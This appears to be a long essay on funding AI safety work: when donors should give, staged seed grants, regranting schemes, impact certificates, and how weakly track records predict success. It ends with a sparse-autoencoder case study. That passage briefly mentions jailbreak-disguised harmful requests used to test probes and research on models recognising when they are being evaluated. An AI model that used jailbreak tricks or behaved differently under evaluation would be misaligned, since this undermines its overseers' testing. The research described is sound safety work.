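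Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* extends the argument to the practice of giving. MacAskill argued that large donors should invest their money now and give most of it during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve very quickly, perhaps by doing AI research themselves. In a draft, he estimated that a large donor might give 5 percent of her philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund suggests 30 to 50 percent. It argues that the more donors give now, the more grants they can look back on and evaluate. An extra billion dollars in 2029 would not replace three years of making grants and seeing the results. Manifund also doubts that a donor can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones.

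Manifund runs a platform that depends on people giving now, and it suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting program, so its enthusiasm isn't surprising. But MacAskill doesn't disagree as much as those percentages suggest. Manifund quotes him as saying that spending that enables donors to give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time will often look best. Manifund replies that most ordinary grants already do this, because they help organizations start and give donors experience. That is plausible for seed grants, but much less so for the running costs of a large, long-established organization.

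### Organizations that need time to grow

An early gift could do more good than a late one, even if the donor learned nothing from it, because it lets an organization start growing sooner. A new organization needs time to work out what to do, build trust among its staff, and get outsiders to take it seriously. More money can speed some of this up, but the time it takes to earn a legislator's trust doesn't shrink in proportion to the budget.

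Suppose a good organization can usefully double its budget every year. If it starts with $100,000 now, it will be able to use $800,000 in three years, but only $400,000 if it starts a year later. The difference matters little if donors have no more to give by then, but it could matter a lot if they have plenty of money and too few good organizations to fund. Many expect such a surplus, partly because of Anthropic's stock market listing, although KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

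*AI safety undervalues founders*, by a leader of MATS Research, reports that applications to the MATS program grow 1.8 times a year for trainees and 2.2 times for mentors, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25 times. At that rate the field would be about six times its present size in eight years, well short of the ten to a hundred times the essay discusses. The essay attributes the slow growth to a shortage of training programs and founders, and to funders sometimes deliberately holding back young organizations. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, whose author had recently started one, likewise argues that existing organizations don't grow fast enough to employ the available talent.

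Both of these come from founders arguing for more support for founders, as both admit. The MATS figures suggest a bottleneck somewhere between applying and working in the field, but they don't show that the bottleneck is money. Some applicants may not be good enough, or there may be too few experienced people to supervise them.

The growth argument is probably strongest in policy. People who urge AI company shareholders to donate now by selling their shares point out that policymakers turn to people they already know when an issue suddenly becomes important. If an AI accident made Congress want a bill within weeks, an organization founded the month before would have little chance of influencing it. They estimated in 2025 that AI safety advocates spent only about $10 million a year influencing US policy, while figures in the AI industry had announced plans to spend more than $100 million against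 regulation. They also cite Social Security, which began modestly, and the limited Civil Rights Act of 1957, which came before the much stronger acts of 1964 and 1965.

These historical examples don't prove much, since people forget the small beginnings that led nowhere, and Congress might have passed the 1964 act without the earlier one. But the point about relationships doesn't depend on them. The training program's graduates will need several years in policy jobs before they have any influence. A donor who waits to see whether they gain it will be funding a later group of students, who will also need several years.

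All of this assumes the organization is worth growing. If an unproductive group doubles its budget every year, it wastes twice as much money each year as it did the year before, and it hires people who could have worked somewhere better.

### Early money for weak projects

In the example, a donor who gives now has a 70 percent chance of funding an unproductive organization. If donors fund a hundred young organizations this way, 70 will be unproductive, and 14 of those will have a good result within the year by luck, which they can use to raise more money. Nine of the 30 productive organizations will have no good result by then. Early funding keeps all hundred running long enough to produce evidence, but donors can't reliably tell from that evidence which ones are unproductive.

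Readily available early money may also change who applies for it. Habryka thinks rich donors struggle to trust anyone with their money because they fear hiring someone who will try to extract as much of it as possible. Chen often hears from very young people who have read that a lot of money is coming and feel they should do something about it. He tells them to start projects that could use the money, rather than organizations that help distribute it. He also observes that companies get more feedback from reality than many nonprofits do, because customers have to think the product is worth paying for. A research nonprofit only has to persuade funders, so someone who is good at that and mediocre at research could keep going for years.

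*AI safety undervalues founders* responds to a related worry, that rapid growth would lower the quality of the field. It proposes letting many people in at the start and setting high standards for research grants and advanced programs. If that failed, funders could still cut back. It predicts that more people would do more good in total even if the average researcher got worse, and adds that the average might not fall at all, because most smart people don't work on AI safety yet.

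Funding organizations before they have results is reasonable if funders are good at saying no later. But saying no gets harder once an organization has a respectable-looking report or two and staff who depend on the money. A donor who gives early could make it easier by deciding in advance what would persuade her to stop.

A stronger version of the objection is that closures are useful. The example assumed that productive and unproductive organizations were equally likely to survive without the donor's money. Suppose instead that a productive one survives with probability 0.7 and an unproductive one with probability 0.41. Half of all organizations still close, but a survivor is now productive 42 percent of the time rather than 30 percent. Waiting is then worth 4.11 units, compared with 3.70 for giving now. Even with a smaller gap, with survival probabilities of 0.60 and 0.46, waiting is worth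 almost exactly as much as giving now.

A donor who thinks other funders are even modestly good at judging which organizations deserve to survive has a strong reason to let them do some of the screening for her. Apart's experience is a reason to doubt that they are. Apart says that the evaluator who handled its application rated only one other grant higher, and that the Long-Term Future Fund turned it down because the fund couldn't afford a grant that large. Arkose's case is less clear. Its best explanation was that funders might have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety altogether. If so, they were judging the project, and may have judged it correctly.

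## Giving a small grant first and deciding later

The donor could also use staged funding, which means giving each organization a small grant now, seeing what it does with the money, and deciding next year which ones get larger grants from the rest. This appeals to people who think young organizations need early money but that nobody can reliably tell which of them deserve it.

### The example in two stages

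Suppose again that each organization has a 50 percent chance of closing without the donor's money, but that $20,000 keeps it open for the year. She gives $20,000 to each now, and next year gives the remaining $60,000 to whichever looks better. The first $40,000 goes out before she has any evidence, so it does good at the rate of 3.70 units per $100,000. The other $60,000 does good at the rate of 4.65, because both organizations are still there to compare:

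0.4 × 3.70 + 0.6 × 4.65 = 4.27 units.

Giving everything now is worth 3.70, and waiting without giving anything is worth 3.26. If she made only one seed grant and held back $80,000, she could expect 4.08, since half the time she would have nothing to compare that organization with.

Giving small grants to keep both organizations open leaves her less to give later. If both were certain to survive without those grants, holding back the whole $100,000 would be worth 4.65. She should hold it all back if each has more than about an 83 percent chance of surviving without her.

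Staging the grant removes the survival problem, but the $60,000 still arrives a year late. How much the delay matters depends on the discount factor, which is the good done by a dollar given next year divided by the good it would do if given now and spent on the same thing.

| Plan | Discount factor 1 | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything now | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
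| Give $40,000 now and $60,000 later | 4.27 | 3.99 | 3.43 |
| Wait, with both certain to survive | 4.65 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Wait, with closures | 3.26 | 2.94 | 2.28 |

Holding the money back beats giving it immediately only if the discount factor is above about 0.80 (3.70 divided by 4.65). A donor waiting with all $100,000 would face the same threshold if both organizations were sure to survive. Holding back less money reduces the loss from a mistake, but if a dollar loses 30 percent of its value in a year, she should give the $60,000 now too.

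The example also assumes that $20,000 can keep an organization open. At Apart Research's costs, that would pay for one person for two months, so her seed grant is enough only if the organization is tiny or other people cover most of the budget. If $20,000 raised the chance of survival from 50 to 75 percent rather than to 100 percent, staging would be worth about 3.92 units, which is only slightly better than giving everything now.

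### The first grants to Timaeus

Timaeus is probably the best-known case of a small grant in AI safety that led to very large ones. In 2023, Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for a six-month test of a new research agenda, developmental interpretability. They thought that a neural network forms its internal structure in sudden shifts during training, and that researchers might learn to detect them. The team expected to know by the end of the test whether the agenda was worth pursuing. Four regrantors gave a total of $143,200.

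Hoogland (2026) reports on his Manifund page that he considered the project a major success because the main predictions had held up in several settings, though one planned analysis remained to be done. He was assessing his own work, and the proposal had already said that he expected the evidence to confirm that the agenda was viable. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, also reached a positive conclusion, but he works for Manifund and says he isn't well placed to judge the research.

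According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), the first funding came in August 2023. SFF added a larger sum, $455,000, later that fall, before the six months were up, so it can't have been acting on the finished test. Hoogland told Manifund that the first grant let his team start months earlier, and that he was pretty sure it helped them get money from SFF and others, because anyone could see who was backing the work and why. Evan Hubinger, one of the four regrantors, had mentored Hoogland, and *Why self fund your regranting* reports that Hubinger's endorsement persuaded two of the others to contribute.

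The seed grant helped Timaeus a lot, mostly by giving it a head start and serving as a recommendation. That is a good reason to make small grants, but it is weaker evidence that funders learn what works from them, since several funders may have been relying on one well-informed person's opinion.

When Timaeus sought renewed funding on Manifund, it asked for $670,000 for four further projects and received $80,680. Coefficient Giving gave it two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, an alignment research organization with a $160 million grant from Coefficient.

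Staging can also work for much smaller projects. Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 for a basic update to his survey of AI safety research, or up to $17,000 for a polished one. Two regrantors quickly gave him $9,000. Richardson reports that Open Philanthropy then noticed the proposal and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. Leech published the survey, but the glossy edition for policymakers never appeared because Open Philanthropy chose not to pay for it. Each funder knew what its money would buy, so a partly funded project still produced something useful.

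### Staging the people who give

A donor who can't judge the two organizations could rely on someone who can, trusting that person with a little money first and more later. According to Manifund (2025), its regrantors usually make seed grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and leave grantees' yearly budgets to slower funders with more money. Regrantors who do well get more to give. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) proposes starting 10 to 15 regrantors on $100,000 each if Manifund raises $2 million, with top-ups for those who make exciting grants. Each starting budget would be about the size of the donor's whole gift.

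Some past grants were tiny. Joel Becker gave Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, $7,200 to work for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch." Manifund chose its examples from 331 grants to raise money for the next round, so they show that a small grant can lead to something large, but not how often.

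SFF has a more formal system for its speculation grants. As of February 2025, about 40 "speculators" had roughly $20 million between them, all from Jaan Tallinn. As SFF explains it, an applicant submits one full application, which goes to the speculators as well as to the next main round. Any speculator can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week. The main round then decides how much the organization should receive in total, and SFF subtracts what it has already paid:

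further payment = max(0, Z − Y).

Y is the speculation grant and Z is the total recommended in the round. If an organization got $50,000 early and the recommendation is $200,000, the organization receives another $150,000. If the recommendation is only $30,000, the organization receives nothing more but keeps the $50,000.

The round also changes the speculator's budget through what SFF calls an impact future. In SFF's illustration, a speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, leaving her $150,000. The evaluators later value the grant at $33,000, measured against the most valuable dollar in the round. Tallinn decides how much to pay for all such grants together, in this case three times their assessed value. This adds $99,000 to the speculator's budget, bringing it to $249,000. If she also serves as an evaluator, SFF leaves out her own scores. She receives no money personally, but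 a good grant increases the amount she can recommend in future grants.

This rewards people for funding organizations early, which few other arrangements do. However, the evaluators may score a grant just a few months after it was made, when the organization has done little with it. The budget grows for the speculator who best predicts what the evaluators will like, which helps only to the extent that early scores predict later outcomes. SFF lets speculators fund things that the round's evaluators are unlikely to value, but a speculator who does so often will run out of budget.

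### Payment by milestone

A funder can instead promise a larger sum and release it as the work proceeds. Resolution's grant from Coefficient is a very large example. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. These conditions concern whether Resolution can use more money, and leave it free to choose what to research.

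Governments usually want more assurance before they pay, and small organizations can find this hard to survive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) originally paid Challenge Fund grantees at the end of a project, after approving a final report, though it would consider part-payments at milestones. A group spending $10,000 a month on a one-year project would have needed $120,000 of its own. After applicants complained, AISI switched to paying monthly in arrears, so the group would have to cover perhaps a month or two of spending itself. For its Alignment Project, AISI also makes the monthly payments conditional on milestone reports, and will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases. These terms still suit a university much better than a new nonprofit with no savings.

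Milestones also cause trouble when the research changes direction. Hoogland's final report on the four projects that Timaeus proposed describes an example. Other researchers independently took up key ideas from one project, so finishing it became less valuable. Someone else built a detector for hidden behavior in models, close to what Timaeus had planned. Timaeus never did a third project but studied related questions, and work on the fourth led to two papers. If donors had paid per completed project, Timaeus would have had a reason to duplicate other people's work.

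The milestone for its first grant was better because it was to find out whether the agenda was viable. A team can answer that question in several ways, including "no." The donor could ask the training program whether its students got interviews for policy jobs, and let its staff change the syllabus however they liked.

A staged plan can also end for reasons unrelated to the grantee. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, wanted one nonprofit to develop AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. In the first phase of this part of its *Safeguarded AI* program, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for an £18 million second phase. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set an October 1 deadline and opened the competition to teams that hadn't received first-phase money. ARIA then cancelled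 the grant. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published that November, attributes the change of plan to the speed of progress in AI. The decision may well have been right, and it freed £18 million for other uses. But a first-phase team could have done everything ARIA asked and still lost the chance to compete for the larger grant.

### Paying early funders back

Under the arrangements above, someone still has to pay before there are results, and gets nothing back if the project succeeds. Impact certificates are meant to give that early funder a return. An investor gives a founder $20,000 in return for a certificate, which is a claim to the credit for what the project achieves. If the project turns out well, a large funder buys the certificate, perhaps for $100,000, and the investor can use the money to back someone else. If it fails, nobody buys the certificate and the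 investor loses the $20,000. The large funder only has to judge finished work.

Manifund began as an attempt to make this work, with a small first round for forecasting projects. *What happened to impact markets*, its retrospective, reports that the small tests "didn't pan out." Few people have the skills of a good early investor, and coordinating buyers and sellers took more effort than such small sums justified. It still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy at scale, but suggests that founders set up ordinary companies in the meantime. Small funders could buy shares, and large ones could pay prizes for good work or buy out the early shareholders at a higher price. That might suit the testing group, which could sell tests to AI companies. The training program would struggle to pay investors anything unless a large funder had promised it a prize.

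A simpler proposal is for large funders that take over a project to repay its early funders. This might also reduce what Manifund calls "funder chicken," in which each funder tries to save money by waiting for another to pay. Waiting would save less if the last funder had to repay the first.

Suppose a large funder takes over funding the 35 percent of organizations in the example that have a good result within a year. If it refunds each $20,000 seed grant, the donor gets back $7,000 per grant on average, and by reusing the refunds she can eventually make about one and a half times as many grants. To keep her money from running down, the large funder would have to pay about $57,000 for each success. That isn't much to a funder about to give an organization millions, but the organization gets none of it. Repayment does good only by encouraging donors to make early grants they wouldn't otherwise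 have made, so the large funder would have to promise it in advance. Some of the payments would reward luck, since two in five of the organizations with a good result are unproductive. Seed donors hoping for repayment would also start choosing organizations they expected the large funder to like.

Manifund has estimated what the early backers of Timaeus would have earned if it had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold return, which would have turned the regrantors' $143,000 into $7.6 million, more than the regranting program's $5.2 million budget to date.

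This estimate is too generous even on its own terms, because Manifund assumes that Timaeus sells the same share of itself every year but ignores that each later sale shrinks the earlier buyers' share. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent each year from 2023 to 2026, the return would be about 27-fold and the stake would be worth $3.9 million, which is less than the program's budget. The 20 percent is also a guess, and the amount Timaeus raised doesn't measure how much good it did. Still, the estimate makes it plausible that the first $143,000 mattered far more than the same amount given to Resolution today.

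### What venture capitalists have that donors lack

Much of this thinking comes from venture capital, where investors typically fund companies in stages. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms. Investors concentrated on early-stage and high-technology companies, which outsiders know least about. They also monitored companies more often if they had few tangible assets or spent heavily on research. The theory is that such a company can waste a lot of money before anyone notices, and leaves little to sell if it fails. Short funding rounds give the investor regular chances to review the company and stop funding it.

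An AI safety organization, which is mostly salaries and ideas, fits that description well, as does a donor who lives far from the people she funds. Tian (2011) found in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing* that more distant investors use more rounds, which are smaller and closer together.

Staging has drawbacks in venture capital too. In Roth's model in *Flexibility Versus Agency* (2018), raising more money upfront makes a project cheaper to carry out, but gives the entrepreneur more money to misuse and the investor less freedom to decide later. Whether the savings outweigh these drawbacks depends on the project. Using another model, Parry finds that venture funding is biased against projects that take a long time to pay off. A donor who judges everyone after a year would be biased against the training program in the same way.

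The analogy also fails because investors have advantages that donors lack. If a startup succeeds, its first investor owns part of something valuable, and one success can pay for many failures. A donor owns nothing, so each failed seed grant leaves her with less to give. Investors also negotiate rights over how a company is run. Kaplan and Strömberg (2002), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, examined 67 investments by 11 venture firms and related the contract terms to the risks the firms saw. A donor who gives a nonprofit $20,000 gets no seat on its board and can't replace a bad director, so she can only decline to give again.

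A donor also has no share price to go by. When a new investor pays more per share than the last one did, earlier investors learn that someone with money at stake thinks the company is worth more. A nonprofit may get a larger second grant merely because it asked for more, or because the new funder doesn't make small grants.

### When the first grant is too small

A seed grant can keep an organization open while the donor learns very little about whether it is productive. Suppose a productive organization with $20,000 has a 0.4 probability of a good result in the year, instead of 0.7, while an unproductive one still has 0.2. Staging is then worth about 3.93 units rather than 4.27. If the grant also raises the chance of survival only to 75 percent, the total falls to 3.73, and staging is no better than giving everything at the start.

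The second Timaeus appeal is an example. Hoogland says his team didn't attempt all four projects partly because it received so little of what it had asked for. It got $80,680 for $670,000 of planned work, so a donor who judged Timaeus on that plan would have learned mainly about the effect of the shortfall. Larger seed grants would help, but they would leave less money for the second stage, and giving each organization $50,000 would leave none.

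A small first grant can also make hiring difficult. Six months of money may suit a researcher who wants to try out an idea, as it suited Hoogland's team, but someone with a secure job has less reason to join an organization that may not exist after that. Timaeus later sought money in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* to extend its runway from six months to about a year. The donor could reassure new staff by promising more money if the work goes well, but she has only one sum of $60,000 and can't promise it to both organizations. Each starts the year with an even chance of getting it.

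For some teams, Coefficient Giving prefers to avoid the problem and "bet big from the start," so that they have enough for computing and competitive salaries. It does this only when it has high conviction, and gives as an example Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Manifund estimates that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, so it wasn't new in the way the testing group is. A donor who can't tell which of two one-year-old organizations is better lacks the conviction this approach requires.

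Reporting also takes up some of a small grant. SFF warns applicants that they have to provide more information to get money faster. By contrast, Timaeus, which received regrants through Manifund, delivered its final report on the second appeal more than a year after the funded work had stopped. That was easy for the researchers, but no use to a donor who had to decide about renewal after twelve months. Such a donor could reasonably ask for a two-page report and a phone call in month ten.

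She also has to be willing to stop funding one of the two organizations, even though she will know the people at both by then. There is a 12 percent chance that both will have had a good result, so she may have to turn down a group that did what she asked. If she splits the $60,000 equally to avoid disappointing anyone, she is back to 3.70 units, and most of the money will have arrived a year late.

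## How much a track record reveals about an AI safety organization

Whether the donor holds back all her money or makes seed grants first, she is counting on learning more from next year's evidence than she can work out today. In the example she learns a good deal, because a productive organization has a 70 percent chance of a good result within the year and an unproductive one has only a 20 percent chance. Those figures are illustrative, and finding real ones would require comparing early judgments of many projects with how the projects turned out. AI safety is too young and too small to have much data of this kind, but investors, business competitions and medical research funders have plenty.

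### Judging before there are results

Venture capitalists' income depends on picking companies that will succeed. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, obtained the records of a successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the scores predicted returns perfectly. The companies that did extremely well had started with much the same range of scores as the ones that failed. The correlation was even lower for a sample of angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies.

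Venture investors had a lot to gain from telling which startups would succeed. About 55 percent of American startups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2009 lost money for their investors, while the 6 percent that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total return.

A business plan is closer to what a nonprofit sends a donor. In 2011, nearly 24,000 people applied to YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition that gave its winners grants averaging almost $50,000. Twenty trained judges, who didn't see the applicants' names, scored the plans that got past the first stage, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared the scores with outcomes for about 2,100 applicants three years later. Higher scores did not predict better survival, sales or profits, either among the winners or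 among those who missed out. Winners with higher scores did tend to have more employees, but that relationship was no longer statistically significant after McKenzie and Sansone controlled for grant size.

They then tried machine learning, with 566 possible predictors for each applicant, and it did about as well as simple models using a few facts such as age and gender. Even the best models typically identified only 20 percent of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. The judges' mark for "ability to manage" did better than the other parts of their score, predicting all four outcomes among applicants who didn't win. It predicted none of them among the winners, so it is limited evidence for a donor.

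Review scores predict the productivity of research grants, but only weakly among the best-scoring ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by percentile, with lower scores being better. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants that it funded between 1980 and 2008 found that better scores consistently went with more papers and more citations. A score about 10 points worse went with roughly 15 percent fewer citations, even for applicants with similar publication histories. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed only the 102,740 of those grants that had scored 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in productivity, a correlation of about 0.09. If NIH could fund only half of those grants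 and picked them by score, a grant from the more heavily cited half would have a 58 percent chance of being funded, compared with 50 percent in a lottery. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations.

Both analyses can be right. Even a slight tendency shows up reliably in data on more than 100,000 grants. It helps a funder that makes thousands of grants a year, but it hardly helps a donor choosing between two organizations.

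All of these judges were comparing applicants who had already passed some kind of screening, so the results don't justify funding anyone who asks. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. But both organizations in the example have sensible plans, so the donor has to choose between sound applicants, which the judges did badly.

The judges may also have been better than their scores, because citations are a crude measure of what research is worth and a good business can fail because of a recession. Someone who judged quality perfectly would still have scored well below 1. This somewhat favors giving now over waiting, since the results a donor would wait for will be just as noisy as these measures.

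The difficulty of judging new organizations is a reason to wait only if later evidence is better, which seems to be true for businesses. Among applicants who didn't win a business competition in Nigeria, simple models explained at most 13 percent of the variation in later sales, profits or employment. McKenzie and Sansone compare this with a competition in Ghana, where similar models explained 14 percent of the variation in profits, 23 percent in sales and 46 percent in employment. The Ghanaian firms were nine years old on average, and the models could include their past sales and profits.

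So a record helps, but these records were longer than the ones either organization in the example will have next year. They also measured what the researchers wanted to predict. A firm that sold a lot last year will tend to sell a lot this year. Similarly, a research group that published four papers last year will probably publish more, but the donor wants to know whether the papers will make AI safer.

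### What reviews of AI safety grants found

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is one of the few attempts to review a whole set of early grants in AI safety and related work, and it is now five years old. Sempere looked into 23 grants from two rounds of the fund that later became the Transformative AI Fund. The fund had chosen them through a mixture of independent voting and discussion, according to its page on one of the rounds, *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The grantees had had at least two years to produce something by the time Sempere reviewed them.

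| How the grant turned out | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As well as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as well as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected. If the six with unknown outcomes all went well too, the figure would be 74 percent. Those six took more than a third of the money, so after two years an outsider still couldn't say what a large part of the funding had achieved. Sempere relied mainly on quick internet searches and was at first inclined to treat a lack of visible results as failure, but reconsidered after following up on some of the grants and learning that a few of these grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

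The two grants that Sempere describes in detail are more informative than the totals. One, for $39,000, went to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant better than expected, but noted that its value probably depended on whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was still uncertain.

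The other grant, of $50,000, went to a community center in Moscow. Its organizer said the money kept the center open until it could support itself, and that it was running 8 to 12 events a week online. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected, but thought the case for the center's impact was much the same as three years earlier. A donor who had waited those three years would have learned that the center could survive and fill its events, but would have been no closer to knowing whether the events mattered.

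Sempere did find that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were proposing seemed to do significantly better than the rest, which supports waiting for a record. This comes from one person's ratings of a small number of grants, and the ratings may favor people who are used to publishing, because they leave more for an evaluator to find. Still, the finding agrees with the evidence from Ghana, and it would be strange if experience made no difference.

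A small donor would see less than Sempere did. Sempere shared the grant-by-grant assessments with some of the fund's members but didn't publish them, partly because a mistaken assessment could seriously harm the person it was about.

Training programs have tried harder to measure their results. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers to the field into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which draws on surveys and on what participants did afterward, estimates that 5 to 10 percent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising appeal by the organizers, cites a preliminary estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. At that price, the donor's $100,000 would produce between three and eight researchers.

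The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that both of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp and that the organizers could comment on the report before publication. They also say that Holton investigated independently. But even in a neutral count of researchers, someone who writes one forgettable paper counts the same as someone who opens up a new line of work.

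It is also hard to choose between programs by their cost per researcher. Many people attend AI Safety Camp and then MATS, and Holton agrees that this rules out a clean comparison of their costs per researcher. Suppose the first program spends $20,000 for each person who ends up in the field, the second spends $40,000, and nobody gets there without both. Each new researcher then costs $60,000, but a donor who compares the two programs' reported figures may conclude that the first is twice as cost-effective.

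MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the 123 replies, warns that engaged and successful alumni are overrepresented. How much this matters depends on how many people didn't answer. Suppose the training program in the example has 40 graduates, 15 of them answer its survey, and 12 of those have jobs in AI policy. The program can truthfully report that 80 percent of respondents work in the field, but the figure for all graduates could be anything from 30 to 93 percent, depending on what the other 25 are doing. Somebody could look up those 25 in an afternoon, and the donor should ask for that.

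### Luck, credit and survivors

Even a complete and honest track record can give the wrong impression of the people behind it. Nanda et al. (2017) studied whether venture firms that start well go on doing well. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first five investments, the rate at which its next 50 went public was 13 percent higher. About half of this difference came from sticking to particular regions and industries. They found no evidence that any of it came from a greater ability to choose or guide companies. Their explanation is that an early success, even a lucky one, gives a firm better companies to choose from.

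Something similar could easily happen in AI safety. If the testing group's first report gets attention because a journalist happened to need a story that week, better researchers will apply for jobs there and other funders will return its emails. Scott (2019) raises the related possibility that an outside verdict changes how hard founders work, which helps make the verdict true. In either case the record would still predict the group's later performance fairly well, because the group would be stronger than before. But the record would not show that its founders had better judgment than those of a group that nobody noticed.

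Work on AI safety also tends to involve several parties, and they can't all take full credit. Sempere gave the fund's grant to Miles somewhat less credit because viewers were also paying him about $12,000 a year. Credit is even harder to assign when an organization works with AI companies. Suppose the testing group finds that a new model is good at breaking into computers, and the company adds a safeguard before release. The company's staff may already have found the same thing, or they may have planned the safeguard all along. The donor can't tell from the report and the safeguard what the company would have released otherwise.

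AI safety work has no measure of success comparable to a venture capitalist's financial returns, because nobody can count the AI disasters that didn't happen. Evaluators instead count papers, video views or alumni, and two sensible evaluators may weigh these quite differently. They may also disagree about abandoned plans, such as the work that Timaeus dropped when other researchers did it first.

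Some kinds of work can also be judged much sooner than others. Kerr and colleagues point out that software investors can find out quickly and cheaply whether customers want a product, while those who back a new way of producing renewable energy may have to pay for a large plant before they know whether it works. Venture capitalists have largely stopped funding such energy projects. Donors would probably be able to judge the testing group sooner, and after spending less, than the training program.

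Finally, donors mostly see the records of organizations that still exist, such as Manifund's accounts of Timaeus and Neuronpedia. Kerr and colleagues found that 75 percent of a group of firms that received venture money between 1986 and 1997 had shut down by 2007, but the remaining firms together employed 3.6 times as many people as the whole group had at the start. Someone who looked only at the survivors would see firms nearly 15 times the average starting size, and would overestimate the growth of venture-backed firms about fourfold.

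### A good record on a doubtful agenda

A track record can give a false idea of an organization, but even an accurate one may belong to a capable organization that is working on the wrong thing.

The history of sparse autoencoders in interpretability research is a good example. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that researchers train to describe the activity inside an AI model as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. They hoped each feature would correspond to a concept a person could recognize, so that they could tell which concepts a model was using.

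*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as the hot topic in their part of interpretability for a year and a half. Donors had plenty to admire. Researchers published many variants and made the method work on leading AI models. Neuronpedia lets anyone type in a sentence and see which features respond to it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 it reported on whether they had practical uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested them on detecting when a user is asking a model for something harmful. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer anyway, and saved certain jailbreaks for the final test. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity.

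The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request. Classifiers that used about 20 features from a sparse autoencoder handled familiar kinds but did distinctly worse on new ones. Further training on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The features helped the team notice flaws in its own data, though the team thought it could probably have found them in other ways.

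Smith and colleagues found this disheartening, but it took similar results from other groups on different tasks to persuade them to change course. Kantamneni et al. (2025), for instance, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on some individual datasets, but that adding them to a toolkit of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. The DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It kept them as a tool, mainly for exploring puzzling behavior in models, and said that some further work on them was worthwhile. *Takeaways*, a companion to the study by Kantamneni et al., also allows that a future version of sparse autoencoders might succeed where the current ones don't.

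Later results for the method have not been much better. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test in which they knew the correct features in advance, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them.

Simpler methods have meanwhile worked better in interpretability. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) explained that his team at DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now prefers work it can check on current models. He drew on Anthropic's research into evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. In that research, a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

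A donor who heard from a sparse autoencoder group in early 2024 and watched it for a year would probably have seen good papers and more people using its tools. She would then have given with more confidence, at about the time that DeepMind's researchers were losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. Her evidence would have correctly shown that the group was competent, but she would have mistaken it for evidence that the agenda mattered.

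Evidence about an agenda usually looks different. *Takeaways* observes that most earlier studies judged sparse autoencoders by technical measures, such as how accurately they could reproduce a model's activity. The informative experiments compared them with a simple alternative on a task that people outside the field might care about. A donor can ask for a similar comparison without understanding the mathematics. She could ask the testing group whether a company's own engineers would have found the same dangers with ordinary tests, and the training program whether its graduates would have got their jobs without it.

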